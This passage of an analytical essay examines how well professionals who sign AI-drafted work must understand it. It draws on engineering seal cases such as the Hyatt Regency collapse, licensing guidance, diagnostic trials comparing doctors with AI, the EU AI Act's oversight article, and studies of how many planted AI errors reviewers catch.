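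Engineer A had been observing the site for over a year and refined the report with a few further prompts. Drafting prose may also involve fewer engineering decisions than drawing plans. These differences help distinguish the report from the plans, but the board doesn't rely on them. Its reasoning suggests that a thorough review of the plans would have been acceptable, but the position statement suggests otherwise.

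The board gives a better answer elsewhere in the opinion, where it compares using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. An engineer who did this would be involved before and after the draft, which is probably as close to "conception to completion" as one can get when the drafting takes a minute. By the board's account, Engineer A skipped these steps, so the board should arguably have been more critical of the report too.

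The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. In the discussion, the board says that AI fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the code's rule on giving credit to others, and cites Case 83-3 on acknowledging their contributions. The formal conclusion, which is presumably the board's answer, is that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. Credit also seems a poor basis for deciding the question, since the software has no reputation to protect. The client has an interest in knowing how the engineer produced and checked the plans, and a note that AI had drafted them would have given the client a reason to look closely.

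### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) explains how the connection that failed got past two licensed engineers. Jack Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm, and the drawings carried his seal. Daniel Duncan worked under him as project engineer and was in direct charge of the structural work.

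In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway directly below, and each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. The company making the steelwork found this awkward to build and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

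The designs look similar, but the change makes the fourth-floor connections hold up both walkways. If each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections, the load on the fourth-floor connections rises from P to 2P. Federal investigators found that the original connection had only 60% of the capacity that the building code required, and that the connection as built had 31%.

A technician at Gillum's firm checked the sizes and materials of the steel against the design drawings, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change to two sets. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He told the architect that the new arrangement was sound without doing the necessary calculations. He later testified that he had done one, but the firm's files contained no record of it.

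The firm had time to review the change. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a chronology of the disaster, reports that the firm received 42 of the steel company's drawings on 16 February 1979, including two that showed the change, and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. According to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, the stamp represented "conformance with the design concept". The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) notes that Gillum said he had not personally checked all the calculations and had relied on his project engineer and design team.

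The technician had compared the parts, which were much the same as before, but the error was in how they fitted together. An engineer could have found it by asking what the fourth-floor connection now had to carry. Anyone who understood which parts hung from which could see, without calculation, that the load had doubled.

The firm had another chance in October 1979, when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

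Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld this. Gillum had argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the steel company, and that he could not be responsible for employees he had no authority over. The court held that custom could not override the licensing law, which made an engineer responsible for the whole project unless he disclaimed part of it in writing. The duty behind the seal was "non-delegable", meaning that an engineer can give the work to someone else but remains responsible for it.

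The court also held that the engineers were subject to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". An officer or a radiologist is usually safe if carelessly signed work turns out to be right, but under this ruling an engineer can lose a licence over a drawing nobody properly reviewed, even if the building never collapses. The court's reasoning, which applied Missouri law, would make it hard for an engineer there to argue in defence that the software had designed the connection.

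### Taking over finished work

The engineers in *Duncan* had failed to review the work at all, so the case does not establish that a thorough late review is insufficient. The Supreme Court of Missouri drew this distinction in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008). An architect had drawn plans for a warehouse and office, then refused to seal them in a dispute over fees. The client hired Bruce Bird, an engineer, to finish the job. Bird reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, changed the roof, moved a doorway and sealed every page.

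The licensing board suspended Bird's licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect, though nobody said that the plans were substandard. The court reversed the decision. The law required an engineer to have "prepared" the documents, which he could do without drafting them from scratch, and Bird's thorough review and changes were enough.

This makes the seal somewhat less demanding than the society's position statement suggests, though the ruling may not help someone who seals an AI draft. The court distinguished the licensed architect from unlicensed subordinates, whose work an engineer must supervise directly. An AI system has no licence, so it seems closer to a subordinate. But the court was not thinking about software, and the supervision rule it interpreted had already been repealed.

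A later Missouri rule, which the court quotes, may be more useful. When the original engineer is unavailable, a successor may take responsible charge by performing all the professional services, including the design criteria, calculations and building code research, but need not redo the drafting. An engineer who receives a finished AI design could do the same, keeping the drawings and redoing the engineering. This would be safe, but it would save little more than the drafting time.

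### Guidance from licensing boards in 2026

NCEES adopted a position on AI in 2025, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's engineers on 23 January 2026. The board's letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that Idaho has not made the position part of its law or rules. It also reports a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses.

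The position requires engineers to oversee and validate all critical processes and to check AI output independently before anyone implements it. They may not use AI to work outside their competence. AI results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data and assumptions. This standard is easier to meet than North Carolina's, because an engineer can verify the AI-designed truss without being able to repeat the search that found it. The position doesn't specify how early the engineer must become involved, which Case 24-2 also left unclear.

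Canada's provinces also regulate engineers. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, is more welcoming of AI. It supports "responsible, transparent, and confident" use and notes that AI tools are already part of professional practice.

Florida's board has been more open about its doubts. Raybon, its executive director, wrote in its newsletter in October 2025 that the state's framework was not built for these changes, and asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. The newsletter doesn't answer directly, but repeats that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the work.

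Regulators also face forged seals. Evans describes freelancers who sell engineering work online under fraudulent credentials, often with real engineers' licence numbers, and warns that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. Evans asks whether engineers will eventually have to use only authenticated electronic seals. Authentication would show that the seal belongs to the engineer, but the engineer would still have to be able to answer questions about the work.

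## Deciding how much the signer must understand

The rules of the four professions range from having looked at the work to being able to do it again. In rough order of how much they ask:

| What the rule asks for | Where it applies | Who or what has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it | Company officers' certificates, under the U.S. Code | The officer |
| Reasonably believes it | Signers of offering documents who want to avoid liability, under the U.S. Code | The signer |
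| Could follow it from the file | Audit files, under the PCAOB documentation standard | The file |
| Could check its basis | Clinical decision-support software that the FDA does not regulate as a device | The software |
| Could answer questions about it | Engineers in responsible charge, under the Florida Administrative Code | The engineer |
| Could reproduce it | Engineers who use AI, under North Carolina's guidelines | The engineer |

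Each row shows the clearest example, and other rules in the same profession can require more. For example, an audit partner's duty over significant judgments probably comes close to a duty to answer questions about them.

The order reflects the signer's effort better than the signer's understanding. An engineer can reproduce the drain's 64 cubic feet per second by multiplying three numbers without knowing why the pond matters, and Florida's questions would probably reveal that sooner than North Carolina's requirement would. The rules for audit files and clinical software don't test the signer at all.

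Florida once set a stricter requirement than the last row for engineers who reuse drawings sealed by another engineer. Under the 1988 text of the Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-27.001 Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer*, the new engineer had to prove that he had "in fact recreated all the work". Under the 2024 text, the new engineer is still expected to document calculations, site visits and research and to produce the records on demand. If every signer of AI work had to do this, there would be little point in using AI, but accepting a bare "reviewed it" would let through errors like the one in the Hyatt walkways.

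### Choosing a depth

Professional rules set a minimum level of understanding. Beyond that, the signer or the firm has to decide how closely to examine each job, and five considerations seem to matter most.

How much the signer must understand depends partly on how much harm an error could do. This is hard to judge because the signer may not know how others will use the document. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) give the example of an AI summary of an incident report. The summary looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. A signer should therefore consider the most serious use that is reasonably likely, which may not be the intended one.

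It also matters whether someone would notice an error before it did damage. If a letter gives the wrong meeting time, somebody will probably ring up. An undersized drain looks fine until the first big storm, which could be years away.

Another factor is how much effort it takes to check the work compared with producing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on software, treats skimming a change as a reviewer's decision about whether closer reading is worth the effort, and concludes that a review system should make claims of correctness easy to challenge. It cites a report that AI agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 code changes a week. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take more than 650 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 16 people. A firm can reduce the time checking takes, for example by having the AI give the source page for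 every figure.

The signer can do somewhat less when someone else, such as a building department, will independently check the work later. That check deserves less weight than people tend to give it, because the reviewer may be relying on the signature.

Finally, a tool's good record is evidence only about cases like those in the record, so an unusual case needs more attention. The PCAOB already asks auditors to adjust their documentation similarly, based on the risk of a misstatement and how much judgment the work required.

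Consider three jobs in which AI has produced the draft:

| | Monthly summary of staff travel costs | Roof truss for a school gym | Estimate of customers' bad debts in a sudden slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Small | Possibly deaths | Misled investors |
| When an error would surface | Within a month or two | Perhaps in the first heavy snow | After investors have relied on it |
| Cost of checking | A few minutes | Much less than designing it | Nearly as much as making the estimate |
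| Outside check | Auditors may sample it | A building department may review it | Auditors will examine it |
| Novelty | None | Little | High |

A manager can sign off on the travel costs after reading the summary and matching the total to the ledger, without being able to explain why taxis cost more in March.

People could die if the truss failed, so the engineer has to understand the loads and how the truss carries them to the walls, well enough to say which part would fail first. The engineer can again ignore how the AI found that shape, and can use ordinary software to test the truss's strength.

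The bad-debt estimate is the hardest of the three cases, although no lives depend on it. It can't yet be checked against a correct answer, and past slumps may be a poor guide. The finance chief should be able to defend each main assumption and say how much the estimate would change if that assumption were wrong. He or she should probably also make a rough estimate before looking at the AI's. With this much checking, the AI saves the finance chief very little time, though it may still improve the estimate.

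### The redundancy dilemma

Relins and Birks think much of the work police forces want to give to language models is like the bad debts. Suppose a model reads a case file and writes an assessment of the danger to a victim of domestic abuse. To find an error in it, an officer has to either know the correct analysis already, in which case the model wasn't needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can save time on this kind of analysis only by relaxing its oversight.

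They accept that review can work for narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task. A face-matching tool produces a match with a known error rate. The officer does not have to check how the tool compared the faces and can add other information, such as the suspect having been abroad that day. But a language model that writes the whole assessment is also doing the officer's part of the job.

The argument depends on the claim that finding an error requires deriving the right answer, which is false for many tasks. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a moment. The same is true of the truss and of mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a job takes P hours to do and C hours to check, using AI saves about P − C hours of professional time, or about seven hours for a job that takes eight hours to do and one to check.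 The dilemma becomes serious only as C approaches P.

Most professional documents contain some claims that are quick to check and others that are not. If the assessment quotes the victim's statement, the officer can find the quotation in the file in a minute. If it leaves out an assault from two years ago, the officer may have to read the whole file to notice. Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead by omitting some evidence or overemphasising the rest, even if no single element is wrong. They also cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use. Quick checks therefore avoid the dilemma only for the parts of the work they cover.

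The dilemma also wrongly equates being able to do the work with having done it. An officer who has handled two hundred such cases knows that assessments tend to go wrong over earlier incidents, children in the house and access to weapons, and can check those three things first. This would miss some errors but take far less time than a new assessment. The officer acquired that understanding over years and can use it on every file, so it is hardly redundant.

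Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. A pause is reasonable for assessments where a serious omission could go unnoticed, but it seems too broad for tasks such as finding every mention of a car registration in a file, where an officer can confirm each result and ordinary search software can look for any the model missed.

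### When the AI is more accurate than the signer

All of this assumes that a careful reviewer improves the work. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer's changes may make the work worse on average. Requiring the signer to understand the work could then raise costs and add mistakes.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

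This study tested giving doctors a chatbot, not having them review its diagnoses. The researchers also refined the prompt for the model's solo runs, while the doctors wrote their own. With only three solo runs on six cases, the model's lead over the unaided doctors was uncertain, somewhere between 2 and 30 percentage points.

Newer trials show that AI can help doctors considerably, though doctors using it usually still score below the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians assessed cases alongside an AI, which made its own assessment and then set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the teams.

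In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on difficult kidney cases. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, and stronger models have come out since. The doctors rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. In another 69 the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and only one of those answers became wrong after the doctor saw the AI's suggestion.

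The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect lies were right 76% of the time with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. Humans and AI working together beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

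This is strong evidence against letting people override an accurate system whenever they disagree with it, but weaker evidence against understanding, which these trials did not measure separately. Suppose an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the signer disagrees with it in ten. The signer is right in three of those ten, and the AI is right in the other seven. A signer who overrides the AI all ten times lowers accuracy to 91%, but one who can identify the three errors and overrides only those raises it to 98%. The signer's overall accuracy therefore matters less than the ability to tell who is right when the two disagree.

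Someone who can follow the reasons for a diagnosis should be better at recognising a good one. The kidney trial does not directly support this, because specialists and more experienced doctors did not benefit detectably more from the AI than the other doctors did, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

People can also improve a team's results even if they know much less than the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered just over a third of quiz questions correctly alone reached 81.7% in teams with AI systems. The best AI on each team got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, so much of the benefit probably came from choosing well between them.

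*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these mixed results. Its mathematical model compares a human alone, an AI alone and a human with AI advice. The best option depends on how good the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the human's. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same blurry scan, a radiologist who treats their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence can end up making worse decisions than without the AI. A signer is more likely to add value by knowing something the AI doesn't, such as what the patient said that morning.

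### What accuracy leaves out

An AI can correctly answer the wrong question. In the diagnostic trials, researchers chose the cases and wrote down the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their cases contained curated information about a single diagnosis, which is very different from real clinical data. If a doctor never asks whether the patient has been abroad, an accurate model may give the best answer to an incomplete description. Similarly, an AI told to use the Rational Method may apply it perfectly to a site where a pond makes the method unsuitable. Someone who understands the work's purpose has to notice such errors, although models that ask good questions will probably catch more of them.

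AI's results in real clinics are less impressive than its results on written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it cannot show whether removing the clinicians would have been better or worse. But it suggests that high scores on written cases are a poor basis for deciding that clinicians no longer need to understand their patients' treatment.

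Unusual cases are another reason to keep a person involved, since a high average can hide poor results on rare ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they typically marked individual awakenings no better than the AI alone. But when they checked their own work with an AI that showed its reasons, they often did better than the AI alone on the total counts, which matter more for treatment. The paper also argues that people handle recordings unlike the AI's training data better than the AI does.

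However, human review is not automatically a good safeguard. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians assessed heart sounds with an AI that gradually got worse. The physicians got worse along with it, even when their own performance was better than the AI's. This result makes it risky to assume that a signer will notice when a previously accurate tool becomes inaccurate.

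A model with many users can also repeat the same error across all of them. If a hundred doctors are each wrong about 10% of patients, they will mostly be wrong about different patients, and a second opinion often helps. If they all follow a model that is wrong about 5%, fewer patients suffer, but the same kind of patient may get the same wrong answer from every doctor. Relins and Birks describe an AI that sorts incoming crime reports and systematically gives low priority to a crime that mostly affects one group. They add that many low-stakes uses together may influence a police force more than any single high-stakes one, and would be very hard to audit. A signer who sees one report at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern. Shared errors are therefore a better reason to have a few people who understand the system examine its results in bulk than to require every signer to understand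 every report.

Someone also has to be able to explain and repair the work when it fails. If the new drain floods a street, the residents will want to know why, and an engineer has to find out whether the method, the rainfall figure or the construction was at fault. An AI may help with this, though its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Routine reliance on AI could also leave fewer people able to do the repair. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the medical evidence and cites one study in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had used it routinely. It describes the evidence of harm as limited, so this is a reason to test people's unaided skills from time to time, not to avoid AI. Not every signer needs to be able to repair the work, as long as the firm can reach someone who can.

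In ordinary cases where an AI has proved more accurate than its users, a signer should probably not change its answer without identifying a specific fact or step that the AI got wrong. The signer's time is better spent checking whether the AI had the right question and facts, and whether the case is in fact ordinary. These checks require understanding, but the signer doesn't need to be better than the AI at the task.

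### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

European law also puts more weight on knowing the tool than on understanding each answer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

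- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Interpreting an output correctly comes closest to understanding the content. An overseer would have to know, for example, whether a risk score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of something or only a high rank compared with other people. The overseer could know this and still be unable to explain why a particular person scored 0.8 or what would change the score.

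For most systems this is a sensible compromise, since nobody could investigate every score a system produces in a day. But it does not give a professional who signs one assessment enough to vouch for it. Article 14 also only requires developers to make oversight possible, so they can comply even if the overseer approves everything without looking.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must each verify it separately, unless this requirement is disproportionate under the law for uses such as policing or border control. Comparing two photographs is much easier than comparing one with a database of millions, so checking each output takes relatively little effort.

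It is still unclear what an overseer must know in practice. Spain's AI regulator published a non-binding guideline on human oversight in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025), while the European technical standard on the subject was still in development.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists directly, including some in policing and the courts. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system without Article 14 ever applying to it.

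## Checking the output: how many errors reviewers catch

Ordinary work can't show how many errors reviewers catch, because an error that everyone missed stays unknown until it does damage. Researchers therefore plant known errors in a piece of work, give it to reviewers and measure the share they find, called the detection rate. Most of the experiments with AI advice or drafts come from medicine, and in several of them reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

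### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each answered 18 messages from fictional patients. Every message came with an AI-generated reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average. Each faulty reply was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

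Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One was a typo in a drug's name, and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were failures to recognise an emergency: one draft overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis error.

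Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since practising doctors know that ketoacidosis is dangerous. The doctors also didn't all send the drafts unread. At least 65% missed each error, but between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited, so at least a fifth of the doctors changed something in a faulty draft and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

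This was a small simulation with only four errors. It doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves. They might have been more careful with real patients, though probably also busier.

### Following wrong advice

In other experiments the reviewer sees the same evidence as the AI and could reach the right answer alone. The best-known example is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

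| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in real screening.

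In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were unaltered, and for the other half, they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

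The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians' AI course did not prevent this drop, though it may have reduced it. The trial, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026, had no untrained group for comparison.

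People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. A low detection rate for AI drafts therefore does not prove that professionals reviewed juniors' work any better.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. The researchers gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored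 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

This is encouraging, and such a signal would be easy to provide. But the researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. In real use, different models sometimes make the same mistake, as they did in the environmental calculations described earlier, and the light might then be green despite the error.

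### Errors of omission

A doctor reviewing an AI-written note can see a false statement, but an omission is harder to notice. If a patient mentions an allergy and the AI leaves it out, nothing in the note shows the doctor that it's missing.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, review the evidence on AI-written clinical notes. They report that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the consultation, and that 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts were omitted from the notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* traces these rates to a study of 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences. Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious, meaning they could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. There were therefore about six serious hallucinations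 per thousand sentences in the notes, and about six serious omissions per thousand sentences in the transcripts.

Omissions are hard even to count. One audit of five AI scribes classed 76.3% of errors as omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in three scribes in actual use, found a far lower share. It confirmed only 6.1% of 1,284 possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. Counting is difficult partly because a good note leaves out most of the conversation, so people have to agree on what belonged in the note before they can call something an omission.

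The evidence doesn't clearly show that human reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in Biro and colleagues' planted-error research caught about a quarter to a third of omissions, and roughly the same share of objective errors. O'Kane and colleagues plausibly suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

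What the reviewer can compare the draft with probably matters more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and treats this as an optimistic upper bound. In another study, 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier because the report itself showed that a word was missing. A doctor who checks a scribe's note from memory before signing it at the end of the day has neither a source document nor a visible gap to go by.

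AI can also mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that people can treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

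Using AI as a second reviewer may help, though AI also seems to be weak at catching omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all of their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

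The best system cost about 30 cents a paper, which makes it an attractive first pass. But it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each, to catch those 71 errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct. A signer who uses such a tool therefore has to check its comments and know the subject well enough to tell which ones identify real problems.

Human review can work well in favourable conditions. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words, unlike most language model errors, often make no sense in context, which probably made many of them easy to spot.

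### Spreadsheets, audit files and structural designs

Experiments that planted errors in spreadsheets and audit files are decades old, and they used work that people had produced. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, who researched spreadsheet errors, students who inspected a spreadsheet alone found about 60% of the planted errors, while groups of three found about 80%. A 1994 study of audit reviewers by Robert Ramsay found that managers were better at spotting conceptual errors and more junior auditors were better at spotting mechanical ones. This fits the distinction between understanding and checking, and is a reason not to give all the reviewing to the most senior person.

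Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers did early research on how well engineers check structural designs, also before language models existed. None of this research gives a detection rate for an AI-drafted workpaper or drainage calculation. The medical figures are a poor substitute, because an engineer can check a flow by recalculating it, while a doctor reviewing a message may have no calculation to repeat. A firm that wants to know its rate would have to plant errors in its own work and count how many its reviewers catch.

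### Whether an explanation helps

If reviewers miss errors because they see only an answer, it might help to show them the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats.

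| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

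Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation.

Some of the 12-point gain may also have come from better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this restriction excluded the cases where AI support made the most difference.

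Whether GPT-4's reasoning was correct seemed to make surprisingly little difference to how often radiologists followed its correct diagnoses. They followed them 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it was faulty. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan. But in the cases with faulty reasoning, a radiologist who signed the explanation along with the diagnosis would have approved reasons that were wrong.

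Other studies are less favourable to explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a model often left physicians' own answers unchanged or made them worse. Showing physicians the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect. The estimates were very imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

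An explanation is most useful when it contains claims the signer can check against other evidence. A signer can quickly compare "The mass is on the left side" with the scan. "The overall pattern is typical of lymphoma" may sound just as convincing, but checking it takes much the same expertise as making the diagnosis.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers learn to trust a tool that has been right before, so Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. That trust is reasonable until it leads reviewers to check the draft less closely.

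Vigilance also fades when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their results, because most of their drafts were fine. Yet about one in every four or five drafts their doctors saw was faulty. If a tool makes one serious error in 200 messages, a doctor might review drafts for days without seeing one. Detection rates could therefore be lower in practice than in these experiments, and as AI improves, the remaining errors may become harder to catch simply because they are rarer.

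Fluent prose probably contributes too, but *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

A draft also influences what the reviewer thinks about. Someone who reads that a child has a stomach bug starts by considering stomach bugs. This effect, called anchoring, may explain why radiologists did so badly with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options feels complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

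Forming an opinion before reading the AI's draft is a sensible remedy for important judgments, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the earlier trial that varied the order, clinicians were no more accurate when they made their own judgment first than when they saw the AI's first. But that trial measured overall accuracy with an AI that was usually right, so judging first could still help people catch the AI's errors.

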